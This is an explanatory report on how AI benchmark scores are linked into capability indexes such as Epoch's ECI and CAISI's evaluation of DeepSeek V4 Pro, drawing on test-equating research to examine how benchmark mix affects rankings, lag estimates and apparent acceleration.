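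Sykes and colleagues (2002) found a similar pattern using real answers from a state mathematics test. All the questions depended on one general factor, and the multiple-choice questions also depended on a second. The researchers tried four anchors, all with suitable content and difficulty. Two drew about equally on both factors, one drew mainly on the general factor, and one drew mainly on the second. The researchers used the result from one balanced anchor as the standard for judging the other three. Both unbalanced anchors gave larger errors than the other balanced one, and the anchor that drew mainly on the general factor gave the largest. This is only one data set, and the choice of standard was arbitrary, but the result is a reason to doubt that the benchmark with the highest loading on the general factor is always the best bridging benchmark. Such a benchmark may represent the set badly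 if the rest of the set also measures other abilities.

Anchors can produce different results for reasons other than extra abilities. Kirkpatrick (2005) linked state reading and mathematics tests using two similar anchors, only one of which included a question that required a written answer. The choice of anchor changed which scores counted as equivalent, by amounts that varied with subject and grade, even though the data met the one-ability assumption.

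Research that relaxes the miniature-test rule mostly concerns difficulty. In *Choice of Anchor Test in Equating*, Sinharay and Holland (2006) found that anchors with a narrower spread of difficulty than the full exam seemed to perform as well as miniatures, in both bias and random error. They called such an anchor a "miditest", which has the same average difficulty as the exam and still represents its content (Sinharay, 2017, *On the Choice of Anchor Tests in Equating*). For AI, this suggests that a bridging benchmark doesn't need tasks ranging from trivial to nearly impossible if all the models being linked score in its middle range. This research doesn't support replacing a mixture of knowledge and coding tasks with coding alone.

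### Scales that span school grades

A *vertical scale* places tests for different grades on one scale so that schools can measure how much pupils have learned. The tests differ in content because older pupils study different material. In *Examining the effects of multidimensionality on vertical equating*, Doody simulated links between such tests. The links were worst when one test measured a single ability and the other measured several. When both measured several, the links were about as good as when both measured one. As with the LSAT, a mismatch between the tests did more harm than having several abilities in both.

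Martineau (2006), in *Distorting Value Added*, examines how changing content affects *value-added* measures, which estimate how much a teacher or school has contributed to pupils' progress. These measures rely on vertical scales that span many grades. Suppose a grade 4 test weights arithmetic at 0.8 and geometry at 0.2, while the grade 5 test weights them at 0.4 and 0.6. Two classes each keep the same position relative to other classes in both areas all year. The table shows their results as distances from their grade's average.

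| Class | Arithmetic, both years | Geometry, both years | Grade 4 result | Grade 5 result | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 above average | average | 0.8 above | 0.4 above | −0.4 |
| B | average | 1 above average | 0.2 above | 0.6 above | +0.4 |

Class A's new teacher appears to have held the pupils back and class B's appears to have done unusually well, although neither class has gained or lost ground in arithmetic or geometry. Similarly, when testers replace knowledge benchmarks with agentic ones, a developer whose models lead in knowledge but trail in agentic work could seem to slow down relative to its competitors, even if that lead and deficit stayed constant.

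This distortion can also arise on a test that seems to measure a single ability, because conclusions about teachers and schools may depend on how the analyst weights the questions.

Li and Lissitz (2012), in *Exploring the Full-Information Bifactor Model in Vertical Scaling With Construct Shift*, used a bifactor model with one general factor shared by all grades and an additional factor for each grade's own material. In simulations, they varied the strength of the construct shift, the proportion of shared questions and the number of pupils. Construct shift strongly affected a one-ability formula's estimates of each group's average ability, and the bifactor model was more accurate. The simulations somewhat favour the bifactor model because they include the kind of grade-specific abilities it assumes.

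Li's dissertation of the same title also reports that the one-ability formula overestimated the questions' slopes, and that its estimates for individual pupils became less accurate as the construct shift grew. Overestimated slopes would also be a problem for the Epoch index, because a benchmark's influence there rises with the square of its slope. If the fit overestimated a benchmark's slope by 20%, that benchmark would count 44% more than it should.

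### How far do these results apply to AI?

Linking uses the same arithmetic for pupils and AI models, but the errors may not be as small for AI models as they were in admission tests. In the simulation of three grades, the error was small because the middle grade was only 0.10 units stronger in one area than in the other.

Pupils in the same country follow similar curricula, which limits how uneven a whole grade's abilities can be. AI developers can choose their models' strengths, and benchmark makers don't follow a common plan. A link that varied between groups of models would be, by Dorans and colleagues' definition, a concordance for the models that had taken both benchmarks.

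For a rough comparison with the school simulation, suppose that a knowledge benchmark and a coding benchmark are linked through equal numbers of models from two developers. One developer's models are equally good at both, while the other's are 1 unit better at coding. The two groups then give links that are 1 unit apart, so each is 0.5 units from the overall link. If the standard deviation of ability across models is 2 units, the RMSD is 0.25, about nine times the value in the school simulation. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 in the Epoch index, 0.5 units is five index points. The 1-unit difference is invented, and a difference of 0.2 units would give an RMSD of 0.05.

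The population invariance test is harder to apply to AI because there are so few models. Suppose that the relative difficulty of two benchmarks, as estimated from any one model, has a random error of 0.5 units. If an analyst has five models from each of two developers, the links estimated for the two developers will differ by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 0.32. A real difference of 0.5 units would then be only 1.6 standard deviations, too small to distinguish confidently from chance. The chance differences would be even larger if some of the models were closely related versions of one another. With 500 pupils in each group and the same error per pupil, the standard deviation would be only about 0.03.

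With small groups, the RMSD will also be well above zero even if the link is the same for every group. An analyst can allow for this by repeatedly assigning the models to groups at random and checking how often the random groups differ as much as the real ones. Developer and release date are obvious groupings to try, but as the study of repeat test takers showed, a link that looks stable under one grouping can prove unstable under another. Models trained on a public bridging benchmark are like candidates who have already seen the anchor questions, and outsiders often can't tell which models these are.

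Exam researchers can also check linking methods against a known answer. *The biggest equating study in the world ever*, a report on exams from Cambridge OCR and Cambridge International, uses candidates' answers to 1,000 real exams to compare 69 methods in 60 scenarios. The researchers split each exam into two artificial versions with some questions in common, and split the candidates into two groups that each "took" one version. The original data include each candidate's answers to the whole exam, so the researchers could compare the estimated links with results the methods had not used.

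AI researchers could do the same with any table in which every model has a score on every benchmark, such as Zhu's table of 96 configurations and twelve benchmarks. They could hide scores until two groups of models shared only one benchmark, estimate the gap between the groups, and compare it with the gap in the full table. Repeating this with a coding benchmark, a knowledge benchmark and a mixture as the shared benchmark would show how much the estimated gap depends on that choice.

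## How much do published AI rankings and trends depend on the benchmarks used?

The most direct test of an index would be to hide scores and relink the models. Index makers' published checks are simpler. They compare predicted scores with actual ones, or change one part of the calculation and measure how much the results change. Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper on the method behind the Epoch index has an appendix of these checks.

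### Where the predictions miss

The fitted formula predicts a score for every model on every benchmark. A *residual* is the actual score minus this prediction. Ho and colleagues found that the predictions explained an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40.

The prediction errors on SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench described earlier differ by developer. Claude models tend to score higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which tests locating photographs. Gemini models do the reverse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on tasks that involve images.

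Residuals like these can change a ranking because most models have few scores, about seven on average in the paper. Suppose that six of a model's scores each place it at 145, while its coding score places it at 152. If all seven count equally, its index is 146. A rival placed at 145 by the same six benchmarks and at 138 by coding has an index of 144. Removing the coding benchmark puts both models at 145, which eliminates the first model's two-point lead.

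Gaps of this size are common near the top. The ten best models in the paper were within about 0.2 units of each other on its scale. That is about five points on today's index, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart in the paper and 20 points apart on the index.

The residuals also slightly understate specialisation. In the example, the coding score has already raised the first model from 145 to 146, so its residual reflects a gap of six points instead of seven. Ho and colleagues tested whether the residuals as a whole follow a bell curve, with mixed results. Their test doesn't show whether the residuals cluster by developer or subject, which would indicate a second ability.

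The index predicts one outside measure, METR's time horizons, well. It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of those horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. But METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so an index that leaned toward coding might predict the horizons well for that reason.

### What changed when the index was refitted

Ho and colleagues' appendix describes several refits:

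| What they varied | Result |
|---|---|
| How many scores a model needs to be included | Similar capabilities, but more outliers when the rule is looser |
| Which benchmark fixes the zero point and unit | Very small changes |
| Which benchmarks are included, at random, 100 times | Median progress of 0.54 units a year (95% of refits between 0.43 and 0.64), against 0.55 in the main fit |
| Benchmarks that developers report, against those they don't | Capabilities 0.12 units higher on the first group |
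| Whether scores from before 2023 are included | Progress of 0.42 units a year with them |

None of these refits removed a whole domain, such as all the coding benchmarks, so none directly tests for tilt.

The second check could hardly have revealed a tilt, because it only shifts and stretches the scale, apart from small effects of the penalty on extreme values.

The random refits are more informative. The estimated rate of progress can move by about a fifth in either direction when some benchmarks are missing, which gives a range of roughly 10 to 15 points a year on today's scale. But even if each refit had dropped half of the 38 benchmarks, only about one refit in 43 would have removed every benchmark in a subject that has five.

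The comparison of two groups of benchmarks comes closest to a test by domain, although Ho and colleagues designed it to check whether developers were gaming the benchmarks they advertise by training for them. They used benchmarks from 2024 or later and estimated capabilities separately from each group. The first group had the nine benchmarks that a leading developer had reported at least once, and the second had ten others. The groups also differ in subject. The first includes two mathematics benchmarks, three coding benchmarks and a cybersecurity benchmark. The second was drawn from a pool that has no mathematics benchmarks and includes games, story-writing, photographs and visual physics.

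The difference of 0.12 units is about three points on today's index. Ho and colleagues equate it with a sixth of a year of progress, though at their own average rate of progress it is slightly more than a fifth. Random divisions of the benchmarks gave a difference at least as large about 22% of the time, so the difference is not clear evidence of gaming. Its small size is also mildly reassuring about tilt, because two rather different sets of benchmarks gave similar capabilities on average.

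However, an average over all models can hide large changes in ranking. If one set of benchmarks raises Claude models by 0.3 units and lowers Gemini models by the same amount, the average difference is zero. The two fits also had only one benchmark in common, which fixed the scale in both. Ho and colleagues repeated the comparison with different shared benchmarks and averaged the results. The spread of those results would be more useful than their average for judging how much the choice of shared benchmark matters.

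Adding the scores from before 2023 lowered the estimated rate of progress from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year, a larger change than any other check produced. It is unclear how much of this drop comes from the benchmarks, because the refit adds both older tests and years in which progress may really have been slower, and the data for those years are sparse.

### How far behind was DeepSeek V4 Pro?

Governments also use linked scores. In April 2026 the US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the best American models, at around the level of GPT-5.

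CAISI's method resembles Epoch's, but it fits answers to individual questions rather than average scores, and it gives every question the same slope. The chance that a model with capability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty δ is σ(θ − δ). CAISI rescales capability so that a 200-point increase triples the odds of success on any question. The fit covers 35 models and 16 benchmarks in five domains, with domains weighted equally and benchmarks weighted equally within each domain. CAISI also controlled the software around the models and the amount of text they could process, which removes one source of error in linking results from different testers.

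On this scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.4 mini scored 749. CAISI also published results for nine benchmarks. The last two columns of the table below compare each American model's odds of success with DeepSeek's. A value of 2 means twice the odds, and a value below 1 means DeepSeek did better.

| Domain and benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6's relative odds | GPT-5.5's relative odds |
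|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity: CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| Software: SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Software: PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| Science: FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Science: GPQA Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Abstract puzzles: ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | 63% | 79% | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Mathematics: mean of three competitions | 96% | 94% | 98% | 0.6 | 2.2 |

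DeepSeek V4 Pro was well behind both models in cybersecurity, abstract puzzles and PortBench, in which a model rewrites command-line tools in another programming language. It was about level with Opus 4.6, released less than three months earlier, in science and slightly ahead of it in mathematics. The single eight-month lag averages over these differences, and CAISI did not publish a lag for each domain.

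Opus 4.6's 199-point lead over DeepSeek implies about three times the odds of answering any given question correctly, but none of its relative odds in the table is above 2. This is probably partly because benchmarks mix easy and hard questions. A model that gets 90% of the easy half right and 10% of the hard half scores 50%. Tripling its odds on every question raises these figures to 96% and 25% and its score to 61%, which multiplies its overall odds by only about 1.5. The other seven benchmarks in the fit may also have favoured Opus 4.6. The relative odds are therefore better for comparing domains than for reconstructing the official scores.

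They are enough for a rough version of the check missing from Ho and colleagues' appendix. The next table averages the logarithms of the relative odds across domains with equal weights, leaving out one domain at a time.

| Domain left out | Opus 4.6's relative odds | GPT-5.5's relative odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Software | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| Science | 1.3 | 3.4 |
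| Abstract puzzles | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Mathematics | 1.6 | 3.3 |

GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro hardly depends on the choice of domains, but Opus 4.6's lead almost disappears without the abstract puzzles. The claim that DeepSeek trailed the best American model is therefore much more reliable than a claim about which slightly older model it matched.

CAISI's equal weights don't give the domains equal influence on a model's score. As in the Epoch index, a benchmark counts for less when a model scores near the top of it. Mathematics, where DeepSeek looks best, therefore has the least influence on its score. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, on which DeepSeek scores 46%, count roughly seven times as much as the mathematics competitions, on which it scores 96%. This is reasonable because models that all score above 90% may still differ greatly on harder problems. But it makes the result a poor measure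 of advanced mathematics, which a benchmark such as FrontierMath would test better.

### Did unpublished tests drive the result?

One could object that the result depends on tests that outsiders can't inspect. Two of the three benchmarks on which DeepSeek did worst are not public. PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished benchmark, and CAISI used a private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, though a few outside organisations may have seen them. The third, CTF-Archive-Diamond, is CAISI's selection of hacking exercises from a platform developed by Arizona State University. CAISI ran DeepSeek on only some of these exercises and used the fitted formula to estimate its score on the full set, so the 32% depends partly on the one-ability assumption.

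Without the two private tests, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, the average relative odds in the published results fall from 1.3 to 1.1 for Opus 4.6 and from 3.0 to 2.4 for GPT-5.5. These tests therefore account for most of Opus 4.6's small lead in this calculation, but not most of GPT-5.5's.

The case for private tests is that developers can train on public ones, on purpose or by accident. A model then does better on those questions than on similar ones it hasn't seen. CAISI notes that DeepSeek looked roughly equal to the American models on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report and weaker on several others. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it can't have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. But someone else choosing in advance, just as honestly, could have left out cybersecurity or added a domain such as writing and reached a different number.

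GPT-5.5's relative odds are 1.5 on the public software benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and 4.5 on the private one. DeepSeek's training data may have included material similar to SWE-bench Verified, or DeepSeek may be better at fixing bugs than at rewriting whole programs, and it is hard to tell which explains the difference. Testing the models on bug-fixing tasks written after they had all finished training would help. If DeepSeek's score fell much more than the others', familiarity with the old tasks would be the more likely explanation.

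DeepSeek estimated a shorter lag behind the frontier than CAISI did, but the two estimates differ by less than CAISI's summary suggests. According to CAISI, DeepSeek's data suggest that the model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, quotes DeepSeek's technical report as putting the model three to six months behind the frontier. The report compares the model's reasoning and agentic abilities to those of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

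The Epoch index is a partial cross-check because it uses more benchmarks and lets their slopes vary. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 149.2, with a 90% interval from 147.5 to 151.2. GPT-5 scores 150, Claude Opus 4.5 150.0, Gemini 3 Pro 153.1 and GPT-5.2 153.3. These scores are consistent with both CAISI's conclusion that DeepSeek V4 Pro was close to GPT-5 and DeepSeek's that it was close to Opus 4.5. The agreement is not fully independent, because Epoch AI and CAISI both use GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified, ARC-AGI-2 and problems from the same mathematics competition.

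Even with the scores fixed, the lag depends on how one measures it. GPT-5 came out eight and a half months before DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch's trend line for the best reasoning models passed 149.2 about nine months before DeepSeek's release. Dividing the score gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 Pro, the highest-scoring model at the time, by the yearly rate of progress gives a lag of between ten and eleven months. DeepSeek's score is also uncertain, and its 90% interval corresponds to a lag of about seven and a half to eleven months on the trend line. All of these lags are longer than DeepSeek's estimate.

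The October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief* reports a somewhat shorter lag in cybersecurity alone, where the best downloadable model scored about the same as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. This is consistent with CAISI's earlier poor cybersecurity result for DeepSeek V4 Pro, because stronger downloadable models had appeared between the two comparisons.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

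Several analyses of the Epoch index have found that progress roughly doubled in speed. Ho and colleagues' rates are converted here to today's points.

| Analysis | Data start in | Slower rate, points a year | Faster rate, points a year | Where the change falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2023 | 8 | 16 | April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | December 2021 | about 8 | about 15 | April 2024 |
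| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 2023 | 6 | 14 | Between non-reasoning and reasoning models |

The newest estimate separates models by type instead of by date. It fits one line to the ten non-reasoning models that set a record for their type, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and another to the 13 record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The reasoning line is steeper and starts nearly five points above the non-reasoning line.

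The three estimates use many of the same models and benchmarks, so their agreement mostly shows that the result doesn't depend on how the analyst divides the data, and is only weak evidence about tilt. Ho and colleagues were cautious about their finding. Their method detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average in artificial data that had none, and the speed-up it found in the real data was a factor of 1.95, just below their threshold of 2.

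A shift toward fast-improving abilities, as in the earlier example of a false acceleration, would have to be extreme to explain all of this change. Suppose the index's weight on mathematics and coding rose from 25% to 75% between the two periods. For that alone to raise the index's growth from 6 points a year to 14, mathematics and coding would have had to improve by 18 points a year in both periods, and everything else by 2.

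An apparent acceleration in AI progress can be partly real and partly due to a change in how much weight an index gives each ability. Suppose that progress in mathematics and coding sped up from 8 points a year to 16, while other abilities kept improving at 4. If the index weighted the two groups equally in both periods, its growth would rise from 6 points a year to 10. If the weight on mathematics and coding also rose to 83%, growth would reach about 14 points a year. Half of the 8-point increase would come from faster progress and half from the change in weights.

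Evidence from narrower measures suggests that at least some of the acceleration is real. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares the index with three other measures. It fits eight kinds of curve to each, including a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and curves that bend steadily upward. It then tests how well each curve predicts later results, mainly over the following six months.

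One of the measures, an index built only from answers to mathematics questions, also accelerated, as did METR's time horizons. A shift from knowledge benchmarks to coding benchmarks can't affect the mathematics index. For the Epoch index, the mathematics index and the time horizons, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, with progress two to three times as fast among reasoning models. Other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on each measure alone, so the exact rate is uncertain.

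A change in mix could affect even the mathematics index, because it covers everything from competition problems to the research-level problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which may need different skills. METR's tasks also range from short ones to long projects. But a change in mix could explain all three results only if it happened within mathematics and within software at about the same time.

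The fourth measure, an index from WeirdML, the benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. Because WeirdML is a single benchmark, adding other benchmarks can't affect its trend, so the result could mean that the broader index exaggerates the acceleration. Epoch AI's alternative explanation is that WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the tasks that developers have recently trained models for. There is also only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out a change of pace.

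Epoch AI itself warns that the acceleration may not extend to all abilities. The measures that show it mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Nobody has yet shown an acceleration of the same size in writing, factual knowledge or judgement.

The jump from non-reasoning to reasoning models is easier to separate from a change in the benchmarks, because some models of each kind came out at nearly the same time. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from December 2024, scores 133.1, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released less than a month later, scores 139.7. The mix of benchmarks can't have changed much in that time, but it could have favoured reasoning models in both months, which would exaggerate the jump without creating it.

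Analysts could estimate how much of the 14 points a year comes from the mix of benchmarks by refitting the index with each domain's weight held constant for the whole period, or without mathematics and coding. If the acceleration still appeared without those two subjects, it would be much broader than current evidence shows. But few benchmarks in other subjects can distinguish among the models of 2023 and also among those of 2026. Epoch AI already runs SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, for its index. A cheap first step would be to run it on as many models from 2023 and 2024 as are still available.

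Progress may have accelerated a second time in autumn 2026. Bogaart and colleagues write that Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 is above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. Epoch's September trend line gives about 168 for early November, with a 90% prediction interval that ends just below 174. The six-point gap equals about five months of progress at the earlier rate. However, Epoch switched to its Bayesian fit that same month, which moved the scores of strong models by about a point on average, enough to bring this result back inside the interval. Models released over the next few months will show whether the slope has changed, but not whether the mix of benchmarks has changed with it.

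### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index to watch for sudden acceleration. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the method. (A system card is the testing and safety report that a developer publishes with a model.) Anthropic combines Epoch's public data with its own, which gives it about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the two datasets, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

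To check whether progress has sped up, Anthropic splits the trend at an earlier model, fits a line to each part, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio above 1 means it has. In April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview, the later slope was steeper.

The ratio between the slopes before and after a split can depend heavily on where the trend is split. Epoch's public scores for record-setting reasoning models rise in roughly a straight line from September 2024 to June 2026. Drawing one straight line from the first model to the breakpoint and another from there to the last model gives a ratio of 1.0 if the break is at GPT-5 in August 2025, but 1.4 if it is at GPT-5 Pro two months later. Fitted lines would be less sensitive to a single model, but the choice of breakpoint still matters when each part contains only a few record-setting models.

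A changing mix of benchmarks could also have affected Anthropic's internal trend. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were below Claude Mythos Preview's level, which made its score more uncertain and gave the few hard benchmarks more influence over it. If a benchmark has a slope of 0.1, a model 30 points above its level should score 95%. Five equally noisy benchmarks at the model's level would then have more influence than 25 of the easy ones. If the hard benchmarks mostly tested coding or agentic work, and Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at those, part of the steeper trend would come from the benchmarks' emphasis on those skills.

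This is only a possibility, since outsiders can't see which benchmarks separate the newest models. Epoch's public index can't settle it either, because the September data contain no score for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic could test this possibility without revealing any benchmark questions by sorting its internal benchmarks by subject and publishing a slope ratio for each group. Similar ratios for knowledge, mathematics and coding would be evidence of a general acceleration. If only the coding ratio was well above 1, the steeper slope would mostly reflect faster progress in coding.

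## How can separate scales be built for separate abilities?

Anthropic would need a separate scale for each subject before it could publish subject growth rates. An analyst can estimate ability in each subject from the general index, link each subject's benchmarks separately, or fit all the scores at once with a formula that includes several abilities. These methods need very different amounts of data, and they differ in whether a point in mathematics means the same as a point in coding.

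### Subject scores on the general scale

Epoch AI publishes a Math ECI and an SWE ECI, which covers software engineering. Both use only benchmarks that are already in the general index. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, each benchmark keeps the difficulty and slope it has in the general fit. Epoch AI then sets aside scores from other subjects and uses least squares, with a small penalty on extreme values, to find the capability that best fits each model's remaining scores.

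Suppose two mathematics benchmarks have difficulties of 150 and 160, both with a slope of 0.1. A model that scores 73% on the easier one and 50% on the harder one gets a Math ECI of 160, because both scores correspond to that value. If its results in other subjects correspond to about 153, and mathematics has a quarter of the influence on its general score, its general ECI is 155.

A model with a general ECI of 155 and a Math ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. On a mathematics benchmark with a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.1, its expected score is 62%, compared with the 50% predicted from its general ECI. Epoch AI estimates that the best reasoning models improve by 14 points a year, so a five-point gap equals about four months of progress. The gap understates how specialised the model is, because the general score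 includes the mathematics results. This model is nearly seven points better at mathematics than at everything else.

These scores are relative to other AI models. A benchmark gets a high difficulty score if models with high general scores do badly on it, even if people find it easy.

Epoch AI gives a model a subject score only if the model scored between 5% and 95% on at least two of the subject's benchmarks. Two benchmarks still leave a lot of uncertainty. To calculate the 90% interval, Epoch AI takes about 1,000 draws from the general fit and, for each draw, resamples the model's subject scores ten times with replacement. If a model has only two scores, one placing it at 155 and the other at 165, a quarter of the samples contain only the first score and another quarter only the second, so the interval covers roughly the whole ten points, or more.

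A small gap between a subject score and a general score can come partly from how the two are calculated. The general index uses a Bayesian fit, but the subject scores still use least squares, which ignores how noisy each benchmark is. Under least squares, a benchmark's influence is proportional to α²[μ(1 − μ)]². A benchmark on which a model scores 90% therefore counts about an eighth as much as one on which it scores 50%, compared with about a third in the Bayesian fit.

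### Why both subjects seem to improve equally fast

The Math ECI and SWE ECI can't show whether models have improved faster at mathematics or at coding. If models improve unusually fast at mathematics, the general fit gives mathematics benchmarks steeper slopes, so the index doesn't reflect the extra speed.

Suppose that, on some true scale, models gain 15 points a year in mathematics and 5 in coding, while the general index rises by 10.

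| | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| True gain in a year | 15 | 5 |
| True slope of the benchmarks | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Rise in score from a start of 50% | to 82% | to 62% |
| Slope in the general fit | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Gain in the subject index | 10 | 10 |

With slopes of 0.15 for mathematics and 0.05 for the other subject, a general gain of 10 points predicts both rises exactly. When the analyst uses those slopes to convert the scores into subject indexes, each index rises by 10 points a year, although mathematics has improved three times as fast.

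The indices can still show when a model departs from the common trend, whether through a one-off jump or because its family of models goes from weak to strong in a subject compared with its rivals. If one model gained 30 true points in mathematics in a year instead of 15, it would score 95% on the same benchmark, and its Math ECI would rise by 20 points instead of 10.

### What the subject scores show about Claude

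These subject scores are the source of the earlier finding that Claude models do better on software and worse on mathematics than their general scores predict. Epoch AI included every Anthropic model that had scores on at least two mathematics benchmarks and at least two software benchmarks.

Two leading models can rank in one order on general ability and the opposite order on a particular subject. Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, a list of work by the statistician who leads the index, includes a comparison from September 2026. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general score but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software. GPT-6 Astra also set a record in mathematics, with a Math ECI of 170. Its general score has since risen to 169 after a change of method, so the September figures are best compared only with one another.

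Someone who used the general index to choose a model for software work would have picked the wrong one, if the benchmarks resemble that work. But the three-point lead equals less than three months of progress at the recent rate, and the uncertainty in subject scores may be larger than the lead.

### Linking each subject separately

An analyst can also link each subject's benchmarks separately, without using the general fit. A mathematics fit estimates every capability, difficulty and slope from mathematics scores alone, and a coding fit does the same with coding scores.

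This avoids the error in the linking example at the start, where a knowledge benchmark set the positions of models P and Q on the scale, so their strength in coding made a new coding benchmark look too easy. In a coding-only fit, other coding benchmarks would place P and Q higher, so their good scores wouldn't lower the new benchmark's estimated difficulty.

Separate links can also show that progress has sped up in one subject but not in another. Epoch AI's study of acceleration uses a mathematics index this way. If such an index rises by 10 points a year in one period and 20 in the next, the rate has doubled regardless of the unit, provided the assumed S-curve is right.

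But points in different subjects can no longer be compared. Each fit needs its own zero and unit, so a gain of 30 points in mathematics and 20 in coding doesn't show that mathematics improved more.

Using the same convention in each subject doesn't solve this. Epoch AI sets the geometric mean of the benchmarks' slopes to 1 before converting the general fit to index points. An analyst could do the same in every subject, but a benchmark's slope depends partly on how much its questions vary in difficulty. If they are about equally hard, scores rise from low to high over a narrow range of capability. In a subject where most benchmarks are like this, setting the average slope to 1 would stretch the scale and make progress look faster. The analyst could instead give the models the same spread in every subject, but this would hide how much more they differ in some subjects than in others.

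Dates are easier to compare across subjects than scores are. If a developer's best model matches the leader's mathematics score from four months earlier and its coding score from nine months earlier, the developer is further behind in coding. This comparison depends only on the order of the models within each subject, so stretching either scale doesn't change it.

### Each subject needs its own shared models

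Fitting a separate link also takes many more benchmark scores than reading a subject score off the general index. With M models and B benchmarks, the fit has M + 2B − 2 unknowns, because each model has one capability, each benchmark has two values, and two of these quantities are fixed by convention.

Suppose 40 models have been tested on five mathematics benchmarks. If 30 of the models took only one benchmark each, they add 30 scores and 30 unknowns, so they do nothing to link the benchmarks. If the other ten took two each, their 20 scores have to determine the remaining 18 unknowns. The fit would match the scores almost perfectly but would be very unreliable.

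The link fails completely if old and new models share no mathematics benchmark and no third group of models connects them. The analyst could then move all the new models and their benchmarks up by ten points without changing any predicted score. The general index can bridge such a gap with a benchmark from another subject, at the risk of linking bias, but a mathematics-only index can't. Epoch AI points out that these gaps are especially common between benchmarks released far apart in time.

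### The trouble with two anchor models

Giving the same two models the same scores in every subject does not make the subject scales comparable. If an analyst fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in every subject, as on the general index, the two models would be 20 points apart in each subject, regardless of the real gap between them.

GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are a poor pair for this purpose because they are at opposite ends of the "Claudiness" component that Burnham found for Epoch AI. The component is borderline, but if it is real, GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet is smaller in agentic work than in mathematics.

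The next table uses invented positions to show the effect of fixing both models' scores. The first two columns of numbers give each model's true position on a common scale, and the last two give its score after the analyst sets the anchors to 130 and 150 in each subject.

| Model | Agentic, true | Mathematics, true | Agentic, anchored | Mathematics, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 135 | 127 | 130 | 130 |
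| GPT-5 | 147 | 152 | 150 | 150 |
| A balanced newer model | 165 | 165 | 180 | 160 |

The two specialised models now look equally good at mathematics and agentic work, while the balanced model looks 20 points better at agentic work. The analyst has stretched one scale and squeezed the other, so the error grows with distance from the anchors and matters more as the best models move further above GPT-5.

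Epoch AI's documentation suggests that its subject scores may have this problem. After describing the least-squares refit, it says that the scale of the resulting values is arbitrary and that Epoch AI rescales them to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Read literally, this fixes both models in every subject. But the sentence may only describe how the general index gets its units, because the benchmarks' difficulties already give the refit a scale and a second rescaling isn't necessary. The published scores can settle this, since fixing both models in every subject would give Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150 on the Math ECI, SWE ECI and general ECI.

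Anchoring doesn't change the order of models within a subject, so Claude Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra on software either way. It does affect comparisons between a model's subject score and its general score, including the finding about Claude. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet is better at software than its general score suggests and GPT-5 is worse, anchoring would hide Claude 3.5 Sonnet's advantage and inflate the SWE ECI of every model that scores well above GPT-5. Comparing models from different developers helps guard against this error. GPT-6 Astra's score would be inflated about as much as Claude Fable 5.1's, yet its SWE ECI was below its general score, while Claude Fable 5.1's was above.

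An analyst who takes subject scores from the general scale can avoid the problem by skipping the second rescaling. If each subject is linked separately, a safer anchor is the average and spread of a few dozen models from several developers, because the models' strengths and weaknesses partly cancel out. This anchor would still make average progress across those models look similar in every subject.

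### A cybersecurity index
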